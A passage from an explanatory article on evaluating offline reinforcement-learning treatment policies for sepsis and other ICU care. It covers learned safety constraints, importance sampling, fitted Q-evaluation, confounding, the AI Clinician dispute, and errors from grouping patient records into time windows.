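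The five mechanisms respond differently when rules conflict. An agent with penalties breaks whichever rule has the smaller penalty, and nobody may notice. In a constrained decision process, no policy meets every budget, so the adjustable penalties keep growing and training may never converge. A mask returns an empty list of permitted treatments. This is the most useful result, because developers can search for empty lists before any patient is involved and ask doctors which rule to relax.

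The same problem arises with robot monitors. LAAS-CNRS, the French laboratory where Machin's approach became a software tool, wants monitors to be permissive, meaning that they keep the system safe without taking away its functions, because a robot that never moves is safe but useless. According to the laboratory's page *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, when the tool finds no set of rules that works, the demand for permissiveness is often the cause. Engineers can then relax that demand for particular functions or add a new kind of intervention. For a treatment recommender, the obvious new intervention is a message telling the doctor that the rules conflict and that the doctor must decide without the software.

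### Constraints learned from clinicians who break them

Writing rules by hand is slow, and experts can disagree about the numbers. Fang and colleagues tried to infer them from the records through inverse constrained RL, which assumes that experts obey certain limits and works backwards from their decisions to find them. The method has three steps:

1. A model trained on the records generates new courses of treatment. The researchers ask it for an unrealistically high reward, on the theory that it will have to break the clinicians' unwritten rules to get there.
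2. A second model learns a cost that is low for the real courses and high for the generated ones. It takes the patient's history into account, because doctors often give different doses to patients whose current state looks the same.
3. An agent learns to recommend doses within a budget for that cost.

The team then counted vasopressor doses above 0.75 µg/kg/min and changes of more than 0.75 between two steps.

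| Policy | Doses above 0.75 | Changes above 0.75 | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.27% | 2.45% | – |
| Earlier RL agent, no constraint | 7.44% | 21.00% | – |
| New agent, hand-written cost | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |
| New agent, learned cost | 0% | 0% | 0.11 |

The agent with the hand-written cost achieved a perfect score by never giving a vasopressor, so an evaluation that counts unsafe doses should also count untreated patients.

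With the learned cost, the agent does use the drug, but its maximum dose of 0.11 seems too low for patients in deep shock. Fang and colleagues present this cost as the better compromise, yet they describe 0.1 to 0.2 as the typical range, and clinicians exceeded 0.75 in one dose out of 44. Some of those doses may have been errors, but it is hard to believe that no patient needed more than 0.11.

Another of their results is inconsistent with a maximum dose of 0.11. They report that the typical difference (root-mean-square error) between a policy's vasopressor doses and the clinicians' is 0.32 for a policy that gives no drug and 1.13 for the agent with the learned cost. If that agent never exceeded 0.11, its error could be at most 0.43, which is 0.11 more than the no-drug policy's. The two results must come from different data, units or versions of the agent.

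It is also unclear whether the learned cost measures bad decisions. This cost rises with lactate, organ failure and mortality, which the researchers take as proof that it reflects the quality of treatment. But sicker patients have higher lactate and die more often even under good treatment, so a cost that measured only severity of illness would show the same pattern.

The method's weakest part is its assumption that experts obey the rules. If clinicians rarely break a rule, such as the one against very high doses, the method may still recover it, because the breaches are a small share of the real data. It cannot recover a rule that clinicians usually break. They usually break the rule in Scenario A, so a cost trained to be low on their records would tend to be low for untreated low blood pressure too.

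## Estimating the outcome of an untried policy from past records

An agent can satisfy every constraint its developers wrote and still harm patients. Suppose it recommends slightly too little vasopressor and slightly too much fluid for every patient in shock. More patients might die, but the agent would pass Festor and colleagues' four scenarios and Jia and colleagues' test for sudden changes, because none of its doses is extreme or changes suddenly. To detect such harm, developers have to estimate how patients would fare overall if doctors followed the agent's advice.

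Off-policy evaluation means making this estimate from data recorded under a different policy. The quantity to estimate is the policy's value, the average total reward per patient. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), by Gottesman and colleagues, uses sepsis dosing as its running example and defines the value as

$$V^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{H\sim\pi}\left[R^{H}\right]$$

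Here *H* is a patient's trajectory under policy π (the whole sequence of states and treatments), and R is its total reward. Hospital records contain only trajectories under the clinicians' policy, so researchers either reweight the recorded patients (importance sampling) or train a model to predict the reward under the new policy (fitted Q-evaluation).

### Importance sampling

Some patients happened to receive the treatment the agent would have recommended. Importance sampling uses their outcomes to estimate how all patients would have fared under the agent's recommendations, giving more weight to patients whose treatment clinicians rarely chose.

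The weights follow from the probability of a trajectory, which is a product of the starting state, the choice of each treatment and the patient's response to it:

$$P_{\pi}(H)=p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Under the clinicians' policy π_b, only the choices of treatment differ. Dividing one probability by the other therefore cancels the starting state and the patient's responses, which nobody knows exactly, and leaves

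$$w=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Multiplying each recorded patient's reward by *w* and averaging over the *n* patients gives an estimate of the new policy's value:

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iR_i$$

Estimating an untried policy's outcome from past records works only if clinicians sometimes gave each treatment that the agent recommends. The recorded state must also include everything that influenced both the choice of dose and the outcome.

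The AI Clinician recommends exactly one action in each state, so a patient whose treatment differs from the recommendation even once gets a weight of zero. Suppose treatment lasts two steps, and clinicians choose the recommended action half the time at the first step and a fifth of the time at the second. One patient in ten then receives the recommended action at both steps and gets a weight of ten.

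With few matches, the result can be absurd. If only one of five patients matches and that patient survives, the estimate is 10 × 100 / 5 = 200, although the highest possible reward is 100. Weighted importance sampling prevents this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iR_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The estimate is now 100, which is a possible value but is just one patient's outcome. The weighted form is biased in small samples, though the bias disappears as the data grow. Komorowski and colleagues, who used the weighted form for the AI Clinician, acknowledge this bias and say their confidence intervals may also be biased.

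Treatment for sepsis takes many more than two steps. In the AI Clinician's data the average trajectory has 14.4. If clinicians match the recommended action with probability 0.3 at each of 15 steps, the share of trajectories that match throughout is

$$0.3^{15}\approx 1.4\times10^{-8}$$

or about 1.4 in 100 million. The chance of finding even one among the 17,083 admissions is roughly 1 in 4,000. A probability of 0.3 may also be generous, since in 237 of the 750 states no more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action.

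Researchers can avoid excluding every patient from the estimate by softening the policy before they evaluate it. For example, they might assume that the agent picks its recommended action 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other 24 actions. If clinicians chose the recorded action 30% of the time, a match then multiplies the patient's weight by 3.3 and a mismatch multiplies it by about 0.0014. Because a mismatch makes the weight nearly 2,400 times smaller than a match would, patients with few mismatches dominate the estimate. These tend to be patients with very short trajectories, who had few chances to differ from the agent. A patient with two steps who matches at both gets a weight of 11, while one with 15 steps who matches at ten gets less than a billionth. The softened estimate therefore mostly describes patients who left the data early, through discharge or death.

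### Effective sample size

Researchers can measure how many patients really contribute to such an estimate:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of patients if all weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one patient has nearly all the weight.

Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, calculated it for several sepsis policies using the records of 500 patients held out of training. In their main policy, R-LLMC, a language model proposes treatments and a learned value function selects among them.

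| Policy | Effective sample size (of 500) | Largest weight, as a share of the total | Steps with a capped ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 500.0 | 0.2% | 0% |
| Random | 1.0 | 98.8% | 0.8% |
| Neural network's Q-values | 1.0 | almost 100% | 17.6% |
| Language model alone | 2.1 | 63.3% | 88.9% |
| R-LLMC | 1.9 | 66.7% | 47.1% |

One patient accounts for two-thirds of the estimate for R-LLMC, so a different outcome for that patient could have changed the conclusion about the policy.

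The numbers are this low even though Lee et al. capped the ratio at each step, using a limit based on a factor of 20, to keep single decisions from dominating. The cap presumably also stops ratios from falling below one-twentieth. A ratio averages 1 under the clinicians' policy, so it can exceed 20 at no more than 5% of steps if the model of the clinicians is accurate. So most of the capped steps are ones where the clinicians gave a treatment that the tested policy would have chosen less than one-twentieth as often as they did. Capping gives these steps more weight than they should have, which makes the estimate steadier but biased.

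Even a large database can contain few effective patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared an AI policy with clinicians by weighted importance sampling on 6,928 patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. If the effective share were 0.4%, as for R-LLMC, these patients would provide about as much information as 28. The study computed its confidence interval from 10,000 bootstrap samples, but these are random redraws of the same patients and add no new information. It also estimated the benefit separately in complex cases, where each subgroup has even fewer effective patients.

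### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) works with single steps, so a patient does not have to match the agent throughout. It estimates the Q-value of the new policy in rounds:

1. Start with a Q-value of zero for every state and treatment.
2. For each recorded step, compute a target, which is the reward that followed plus the discounted Q-value of what the new policy would do next.
3. Train a model to predict these targets from the state and the treatment the patient actually received.
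4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions settle, then average the Q-values of the policy's recommendations over the patients' starting states.

*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a study of steroid treatment, writes one round as

$$Q_{k+1}=\arg\min_{f}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\left[\left(r+\gamma\,Q_k(s',\pi(s'))-f(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

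where *D* is the recorded data and *f* the model being trained. Suppose that in some state 80% of patients survive on the recommended final dose, which makes that dose worth 60 points. In the next round, a step that leads to this state has a target of 0.99 × 60 = 59.4. In this way information about survival moves backwards, one step per round, until it reaches the start of treatment.

A patient who received the recommended dose at four of 15 steps still contributes to FQE, whereas strict importance sampling discards them. However, FQE depends on the model. If hardly any patients in a given state received the recommended dose, the model must extrapolate that dose's value from other doses or other patients, and the extrapolated value then enters the targets for all earlier steps. Lee et al. rightly point out that the effective sample size of the weights is not the sample size behind FQE, so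 an effective sample size of 1.9 does not invalidate an FQE result. But it does mean that the policy and the clinicians rarely agree for long, so FQE relies heavily on extrapolation.

Researchers sometimes skip this procedure and use the Q-values that the agent learned in training. These are far too optimistic, because the agent selects the actions with the highest estimates, including those that are high by chance. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) studied clot-preventing drugs in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. Across about 450 runs, the gains estimated from the agent's own Q-values were 5 to 131 times as large as those estimated by FQE. Importance sampling had an effective sample size of 0.21%, about a forty-eighth of the required minimum, so the study used FQE as the least problematic option.

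Even policies that behave sensibly can be impossible to rank. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, trained policies with three techniques. All of them gave more vasopressor when MAP was lower, as a doctor would expect, but estimates from weighted importance sampling and FQE varied widely, with overlapping confidence intervals.

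### The values 99.5, 90 and 0

Festor and colleagues used off-policy evaluation to check whether retraining the AI Clinician for safety had made it less effective. They resampled the data 2,000 times and reported each policy's median value and interquartile range (the middle half of the results). If we ignore discounting and penalties, a value *V* on the AI Clinician's scale of −100 to 100 corresponds to a survival rate of (*V* + 100)/200.

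| Policy | Median value | Interquartile range | Survival rate this would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 99.5 | 99.5 to 99.5 | 99.75% |
| Retrained agent | 90 | 89.2 to 90 | 95% |
| Clinicians | 0 | −1.5 to 0.6 | 50% |

None of these survival rates is believable. Komorowski and colleagues give the actual mortality in the AI Clinician's data as 22.5%, so the clinicians' value should be 77.5 − 22.5 = 55. Small effective samples cannot explain the estimate of 0, because evaluating clinicians on their own records requires no reweighting. A mortality of 0.25% for the original agent would be about one-sixtieth of that in either group of the trial by Peake and colleagues.

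Discounting makes the numbers harder to explain. With the 2018 system's discount of 0.99, a policy that saved every patient would score about 87 on an average trajectory of 14.4 steps, because the survival reward comes at the end. If the 2022 study used hourly steps, as its number of decision points suggests, the maximum for an average stay would be about 56. A score of 99.5 would require treatment to end after one or two steps. The figures cannot be differences from the clinicians' value either, since that value is 55 and the improvement could be at most 45.

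The original agent's interquartile range has no width to one decimal place, which suggests one possible explanation for the 99.5. A few survivors with short trajectories may have carried nearly all the weight, in which case almost every resample would return the same near-perfect score. The effective sample size would show whether this happened, but Festor and colleagues do not report it in the main text. Converting these values into lives saved is not justified until someone explains the scale.

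The comparison between the two agents would be flawed even if every estimate were exact, because Festor and colleagues scored the original agent on survival alone but deducted 30 points from the retrained agent's score for each unsafe decision. The two scores alone can't show why the retrained agent's was 9.5 points lower. Without discounting, survival could have stayed the same while the retrained agent made about 0.32 unsafe decisions per patient, or the agent could have made no unsafe decisions while survival fell by 4.75 percentage points, which would mean almost five more deaths per 100 patients.

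The number of unsafe decisions provides a rough check on the reported value. The retrained agent made 18,929 of them, or about 1.1 per patient if the study used the same 17,083 admissions. That rate would lower the agent's value by 33 points, to 67 even if every patient survived, but the reported value is 90. Patients might reach fewer dangerous states under the agent's treatment than they did under the clinicians', but that would have to eliminate most of the unsafe decisions to explain the difference.

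Festor and colleagues recognise that the penalty alone should lower the retrained agent's value. They argue that the agent scores far above clinicians despite the harsher reward, and this argument is sound if the estimates are reliable. But they also conclude that retraining did not harm performance and that the usual trade-off between performance and safety is "not really apparent here". To support that conclusion, they would have to score the original and retrained agents on survival alone. Jia and colleagues' experiment allows a fairer comparison because their penalty left the reward unchanged. In that experiment, the safer agent lost most of its estimated advantage over clinicians.

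*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* offers a better way to give such values a clinical meaning. It sorted patients into 20 groups by expected return and counted how many in each group had survived, which links each range of returns to a survival rate. The check covers only treatment that clinicians gave, so even if expected return predicts survival well under their policy, it may predict it badly under the agent's.

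### Unrecorded reasons for treatment

Doctors base treatment partly on factors that the database doesn't record, such as whether a patient looks worse than an hour ago. If these factors also affect survival, they confound comparisons between treatments, making a treatment look better or worse than it is.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. A group of 100 patients have the same recorded state, but 50 look well at the bedside and 50 look ill. The vasopressor has no effect on anyone, and 90% of the patients who look well survive, compared with 50% of those who look ill. Doctors give the drug to 5 of the patients who look well and 45 of those who look ill.

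| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Look well (90% survive) | 5 | 45 |
| Look ill (50% survive) | 45 | 5 |
| Survival overall | 54% | 86% |

The drug appears to reduce survival by 32 percentage points. Importance sampling and FQE would both make the same error, because both treat the 100 patients as interchangeable. Adding more patients would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

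Confounding can also make a drug look better than it is. In the comfort-care cases that Ren and Liao discuss, doctors stopped vasopressors because they expected the patients to die, so stopping the drug appears to cause death. Ren and Liao add that FQE can't detect whether an agent follows clinical principles.

Treatments left out of the analysis are another source of error. Gottesman and colleagues note that an analysis restricted to fluids and vasopressors assumes the doctor controls nothing else. If the doctors whose doses happened to match the agent's also gave antibiotics sooner, the agent gets credit for the effect of the earlier antibiotics.

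*Learning from the Unseen* (2026) tested how much such gaps can matter. It used MIMIC-III data to estimate an accumulated organ-failure score (lower is better) for simple fluid policies. One estimator assumed that the recorded treatments were the ones given, and the other allowed for hidden actions.

| Policy | Standard estimate (95% interval) | Allowing for hidden actions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
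| Always give fluid | 66.29 (63.78 to 68.79) | 62.10 (60.16 to 64.04) |
| Never give fluid | 67.15 (62.42 to 71.88) | 68.63 (67.03 to 70.22) |

The standard method showed no clear difference between the two policies, while with the new method, giving fluid to everyone came out clearly better. The new estimate is not necessarily closer to the truth, since it depends on its own assumptions about hidden factors. A developer could have reached either conclusion from the same patient data, depending on the method used.

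The stroke study shows that a statistically significant improvement can still be the result of confounding. Under a standard reward, FQE estimated an improvement of 0.0069 for the agent (95% confidence interval 0.0001 to 0.014), which was barely significant. When the researchers added an intermediate reward, the estimate rose to 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* warns that a reader following standard practice could take this for strong evidence. But when the study compared five families of algorithms under a common reward, it found no positive evidence for any of them.

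Researchers can at least check the weights against the characteristics that the database records. If the weights are correct, the reweighted patients should resemble the whole group in age, blood pressure, lactate and so on. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) applied this check to sepsis data and found that balance was achievable only for about the first two time steps. Restricting the number of possible treatments improved balance, and shorter trajectories might too. The paper also cautions that capped and self-normalised weights, the usual remedies for unstable estimates, are not valid for this check. The average trajectory in the AI Clinician's data has more than 14 steps, so the check cannot show that the comparison is fair for most of a patient's treatment.

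### Patients whose care matched the recommendation

Developers often support their estimates with the simpler finding that patients did best when their actual treatment was close to the recommended one. Komorowski and colleagues reported in 2018 that, in a large group of patients separate from the AI Clinician's training data, mortality was lowest among those whose doses matched its recommendations.

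An agent with no medical knowledge could produce this pattern. If it recommended a low vasopressor dose to everybody, mortality would rise with distance from the recommendation, because patients who received far more than that were mostly in deep shock and died more often. A better agent adapts its advice to the patient's state, which removes some of this effect, but only as far as the state captures how ill the patient is. Jia and colleagues' two agents showed that the pattern also does not reveal sudden dose changes.

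VentPilot, an offline RL system that recommends ventilator settings, is a recent example. Its developers, from Seoul National University Hospital, Mayo Clinic, Weill Cornell and New York University, published their results in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on 1 October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) describes the study, which included 4,296 adults. The developers used data from 3,002 of them to build the system, which also took account of intensive-care doctors' preferences.

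| Validation group | Patients | Extra ventilator-free days with closer agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul National University Hospital | 283 | 5.0 |
| Mayo Clinic | 1,011 | 3.1 |

The developers weighted the patients to make those with more and less agreement comparable. The benefit also appeared at a second hospital in another country, so it is unlikely to be specific to the Korean data. However, the benefit was smaller there, and the Korean group, which showed the larger benefit, had fewer patients.

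No patient in the study received treatment guided by VentPilot. Nonalgorithmic points out that doctors and VentPilot may agree more often when a patient is easy to manage. Weighting can correct for this only if the relevant differences between patients were recorded. Agreement is also measured over the same days in which patients recover or deteriorate. A patient who improves quickly needs ordinary settings, on which doctor and software will agree, so recovery could cause the agreement instead of resulting from it. Data from a second hospital do not solve either problem if the same kinds of patients are easy to manage there.

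The developers also used FQE, which favoured VentPilot over the clinicians. That result is in units of the study's reward, so it does not confirm the figures of 5.0 or 3.1 days. It also relies on the same records, with the same gaps. According to Nonalgorithmic, the developers acknowledge the limits of a retrospective study and call for further clinical evaluation.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

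These problems arose in a dispute over the AI Clinician soon after it appeared. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) challenged its evaluation in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, and Komorowski and colleagues replied within weeks. The most important exchange concerns a policy that never gives fluid or vasopressors. Jeter and colleagues estimated its value by weighted importance sampling, and in most of their runs the estimate was higher than the clinicians’.

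The zero-drug policy scored higher than the clinicians' policy, although nobody believes that withholding all treatment from patients with sepsis would save lives. Komorowski and colleagues answer that its estimate can't be compared with the others because the method discards every patient who received a drug, leaving only the healthiest. They deny that the AI Clinician benefits in the same way, because it gives more vasopressor than clinicians do. They add that the clinicians' policy is closer to the zero-drug policy than the AI Clinician's is, yet scored lowest of the three.

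This reply refutes the charge that the AI Clinician scores well by withholding treatment, but it does not show that the estimator is reliable. Importance sampling is supposed to correct for the better health of untreated patients by giving more weight to the rare sick patients who went untreated. If it ranks withholding treatment above ordinary care, either the recorded states miss much of what makes patients sick or there are too few patients to reweight. Either fault could also distort the AI Clinician's estimate, and nobody can predict the direction from its doses.

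This explanation may not fit the case. Komorowski and colleagues elsewhere criticise Jeter and colleagues for using only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. If the zero-drug estimate came from that group, there were no untreated patients for it to favour. The result would then have to come from softened probabilities or some similar adjustment, and would reflect unstable weights more than healthy patients.

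Jeter and colleagues' failure to reproduce the AI Clinician's results is weak evidence against it, because they built their own model on a fraction of the data. They also left out patients who never needed a vasopressor, which removed the decision whether to start one. Alongside their own agent's suggestions, they showed the record of a patient whose MAP stayed around 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues object that one example from a different model proves nothing, and that external factors probably explain why the doctors tolerated such a low pressure. They may well be right, but unrecorded factors like these make off-policy evaluation unreliable.

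In defence of their model, Komorowski and colleagues report simulating 2.5 million trajectories under the clinicians' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and the average trajectory lasted 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42. This confirms that the model reproduces what clinicians did, but it does not test the model's predictions for treatments that clinicians rarely gave. Whether the agent is better than the clinicians depends on those predictions.

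They write that with importance sampling, "little inference can be drawn" when the agent and the clinicians disagree, whichever of them was right. But the agent can improve on clinicians only by disagreeing with them, so the estimate of its benefit comes mainly from patients for whom its advice would have changed little.

The two groups agreed on more than the tone suggests. Komorowski and colleagues call off-policy evaluation a very difficult problem, and had helped Gottesman's group write guidelines for RL in healthcare, published in January 2019. They defend their method as arguably the best available at the time, which is a reasonable defence of a proof of concept but would be a poor reason for a hospital to trust the result.

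Later work has strengthened the critics' case. A position paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024), reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. (A dynamic treatment regime is a rule for adjusting treatment as the patient's condition changes.) The ranking of RL algorithms varied considerably with the evaluation method and the choice of states, actions and rewards. In some cases a random policy outperformed RL. Errors in the timing of the recorded data can inflate the estimates further.

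The position paper criticises the field for omitting simple baselines, and the zero-drug policy shows how useful they are. Before developers report that their agent beats clinicians, they can run the same estimator on a policy that gives nothing, one that chooses at random and one that gives everybody the same dose. If any of these also scores higher than clinicians, the agent's score is no evidence of benefit. An estimator that passes this test can still misjudge a plausible policy, but the test takes only a few hours of computing and puts no patient at risk.

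## Experiments with simulated patients and the timing error in sepsis data

In a simulator, developers can test doses that no patient in the records received. They let the agent give a virtual patient a full course of treatment, record the outcome, then return the same patient to the starting point and try another policy. The difference in outcomes is the true effect of changing the policy within the simulation, because doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing treatments can't distort it.

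Jia and colleagues' test for sudden dose changes did not show whether their agent's recommendations would settle or fluctuate once patients received them. A simulator can show this, because the agent's doses determine the simulated patient's next state at each step.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies of offline RL in healthcare. Only two had tested their agents in a simulated environment and three in a prospective human trial. The other 45 relied on past records alone.

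### A dose paired with its own effect

Vital signs, test results and drug changes enter a patient's record at irregular times, so researchers usually group them into time windows of equal length, one for each step. Sun and Tang (2025) write in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that nearly all sepsis studies adopted the AI Clinician's four-hour windows.

Pairing the state and the action from the same window gets the timing wrong. The state summarizes measurements from the whole window, but staff chose the treatment earlier. By the end of the window, the drug may have changed the measurements that are supposed to explain why staff gave it.

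Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo analysed this error in *Off by a beat* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). According to Emory University, where Tang works, they found it in 80% of the papers on RL for sepsis treatment that they examined, including their own earlier work.

Consider an invented patient whose MAP has fallen to 50 by eight in the morning. A nurse raises the vasopressor to 0.7 µg/kg/min. After half an hour the pressure climbs to 102 and stays there for the rest of the window, while the nurse gradually lowers the dose. The average for the window is (0.5 × 50 + 3.5 × 102) / 4 = 95.5. If the researchers record the highest vasopressor dose in each window, as Sun and Tang do, the database contains these rows:

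| Window | Average MAP | Highest vasopressor dose (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| 04:00–08:00 | 58 | 0 |
| 08:00–12:00 | 95.5 | 0.7 |
| 12:00–16:00 | 80 | 0.1 |

In the middle row, the nurse chose a top-level dose for a patient in shock, and the dose then raised the patient's blood pressure. The row pairs the dose with the raised pressure, so it wrongly appears that the patient had high blood pressure before the dose.

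The fix is to shift the actions back by one step. If *s*ₖ is the state that summarises window *k* and *u*ₖ is the treatment given during it, the training data change from

$$(s_k,\,u_k)\quad\text{to}\quad(s_k,\,u_{k+1})$$

The dose of 0.7 is now paired with the average pressure of 58, and the later dose of 0.1 is paired with the pressure of 95.5, which makes clinical sense in both cases.

An agent trained on the uncorrected rows learns from treatment decisions that clinicians never made. Emory University reports that such agents would overtreat or undertreat in nearly half of patient states. In simulations based on clinical data, an agent with the timing error did not change mortality, while correcting the error reduced mortality by 8–10%. The university does not say whether this reduction is relative or absolute. At the 22.5% mortality in the AI Clinician's data, a relative reduction would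 save about two patients in 100, and an absolute reduction would save eight to ten.

The contrast between the two agents is more credible than the size of the benefit, which depends on how well the simulation predicts patients' responses. The result is still serious for the field. Tang warns that when the test data contain the same misalignment, the agent's scores look excellent and the flaw stays hidden. None of the off-policy estimators would reveal it, because they all assume that states and actions are paired correctly. A simulator fitted to misaligned records would also hide it.

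### What the error could do to scenarios A and B

Festor and colleagues' counts of unsafe decisions also depend on which dose they compared with which blood pressure. If their 2022 study took both from the same time window, as is usual in work that builds on the AI Clinician, some of its labels are wrong. This whole subsection assumes that it did, which is an inference from the AI Clinician's design.

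The invented patient's treatment would be labelled an unsafe decision in scenario B, which requires a MAP above 95 and a vasopressor dose above 0.65. Any successful rescue with a high dose could produce the same label. This would help explain why unsafe decisions in B were more common in patients with more organ failure, because these patients need such doses. Clinicians' decisions were labelled unsafe at only 2.5% of the at-risk points in B, so a modest number of mislabelled rescues could account for much of the total.

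The timing error could affect the count for scenario A, untreated low pressure, in several ways. Suppose the windows last an hour, a patient's MAP drops from 62 to 50 at 9:15, and a doctor starts a vasopressor at 10:05. The 9:00 window has an average MAP of 53 and no treatment, so it counts as unsafe. With the actions shifted, the same low pressure is paired with the vasopressor and counts as treated. If a doctor instead reacts within minutes and the pressure recovers, the hour's average may be above 55, and the good decision is not counted. Scenario A would then include slow responses and leave out quick ones, which would inflate the clinicians' 54%.

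The opposite can also happen. If a nurse stops the vasopressor at 9:10 and the patient's blood pressure then collapses, the window still counts as treated because it contains a vasopressor, although the patient received none while the pressure was low. Only a recount could show which effect is larger.

The timing error would distort the comparison between clinicians and the agent more than it would distort either count. The agent recommends a dose after receiving a summary of the whole window, whereas the clinicians had to choose theirs before most of those measurements existed. An agent that withholds the vasopressor at an average MAP of 95.5 looks safer than the nurse who gave it at 50, but that average includes readings taken after the drug had worked. The agents' advantage over clinicians was small, and this bias could produce some or all of it.

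### Shifting the actions can reverse cause and effect

The correction also has a drawback. Frost and colleagues studied 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV. They looked for cases where staff raised the insulin rate in response to a high glucose reading, or reduced or stopped it in response to a low one. Staff responded quickly, after a median of 14 minutes for high glucose and 8 minutes for low.

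A reading and the response to it therefore usually fall in the same window. Once researchers shift the actions, the insulin change appears to respond to the glucose in the previous window, and the reading that prompted it looks like a consequence. Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of such pairs, and in a larger share as the windows got wider. Simple geometry explains why it is so common. Two events *L* minutes apart, placed at random, share a window of *W* minutes with probability

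$$1-\frac{L}{W}$$

For a delay of 14 minutes, that is 77% with one-hour windows and 94% with four-hour windows.

Vasopressors act within minutes, and nurses adjust them often, so sepsis data probably have the same problem. If a patient collapses at 9:00 and gets a vasopressor at 9:15, the shifted data show someone who was stable, received a vasopressor and then collapsed. An agent could learn from this that the drug is dangerous.

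Both errors come from the windows, which also hide short episodes. A patient who spends half an hour at a MAP of 45 and the rest of a four-hour window at 75 has an average of about 71 and is not counted in scenario A. Researchers could count unsafe scenarios more accurately by using the original times instead of the windows. They could find each moment when MAP fell below 55, check which drugs were running, and see what staff gave in the next 15 or 30 minutes. That count would separate a slow response from no response.

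### An insulin trial with 30 virtual patients

To measure how much windows harm an agent's performance, Frost and colleagues needed a setting where they knew the ground truth. They used a version of the UVA/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator with ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. The virtual patients differ in characteristics such as insulin sensitivity and how fast their stomachs empty. The agent sets the insulin infusion for up to 48 hours and earns reward for keeping glucose in a healthy range.

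Another RL agent, which had learned by trial and error in the simulator, played the clinician. The researchers chose a version that reached only 70–80% of its best performance, to leave room for improvement. Each of its decisions stayed in effect for a random period of between ten minutes and two hours, to imitate the irregular timing of care. The researchers prepared four training sets from its records, trained three algorithms on each, and had the resulting agents treat six patients excluded from training.

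| Training data | Performance in the simulator | Estimate by fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision times | Clearly better than the simulated clinician for two of the three algorithms | Close to the truth |
| A decision every 10 minutes | No better than the clinician, apart from modest gains with one algorithm | Close to the truth |
| 2-hour windows | No better than the clinician | Far too high |
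| 4-hour windows | Worse than the clinician for all three algorithms | Far too high |

Agents trained on windowed data performed up to 60% worse than those trained on the original times. For the agents trained on windowed data, fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times their actual returns. A developer with only the records would have seen a large apparent improvement and might have proposed a clinical trial of an agent that was worse than existing care.

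The researchers had already shifted the actions in these data, so the loss is in addition to any caused by the kind of timing error Tang's team describes. Behavioural cloning, which only imitates recorded decisions, was the algorithm that did no better than the clinician even on the original data.

The ten-minute data failed for a different reason. They contain no averages, but they present a two-hour infusion as twelve separate decisions, so the agent learns to expect a chance to correct its dose every ten minutes. When the next decision comes two hours later, a dose that was meant to be brief continues for far too long. Frost and colleagues instead recommend that the agent learn from the true interval Δt between decisions, with the target

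$$r+\gamma^{\Delta t}\,V(s')$$

where *r* is the reward collected during the interval and *V*(*s*′) is the value of the next state. A state that arrives after two hours then counts for less than one that arrives after ten minutes. This is a semi-Markov decision process.

*The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026), an earlier version of the study, reports the same pattern in a gridworld, a simple game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into lava. Only agents trained on the original timing beat the expert that had generated the data. This makes it less likely that the pattern is due to a peculiarity of the diabetes simulator, though a game provides no evidence about medicine.

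There are reasons to expect a smaller effect in sepsis. The simulated patients have only a handful of measurements, so averaging removes a larger share of the agent's information. The decision times were random, whereas real doctors return sooner to a patient who is deteriorating. The agents trained on four-hour windows were tested with at most two hours between decisions. Some of their performance loss must come from this mismatch, though a real ward would not keep to a four-hour schedule either. The team also tested only algorithms that learn values or doses directly from the data. The AI Clinician first builds a table of transition probabilities, and it is still unknown how much windows harm that approach.

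The accuracy of fitted Q-evaluation on the original data does not justify trusting it on hospital records, because the simulated clinician's doses depended only on recorded variables.

### Shorter steps are harder to evaluate

If dividing patient records into time windows causes harm, shorter windows should cause less. Ten of the 13 earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list used only four-hour steps. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours, using past records of 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III rather than simulated patients. They correctly assigned each treatment to the window after the state. To compare the policies on equal terms, they translated each policy's doses into the other step lengths and tested every policy on all four versions of the data.

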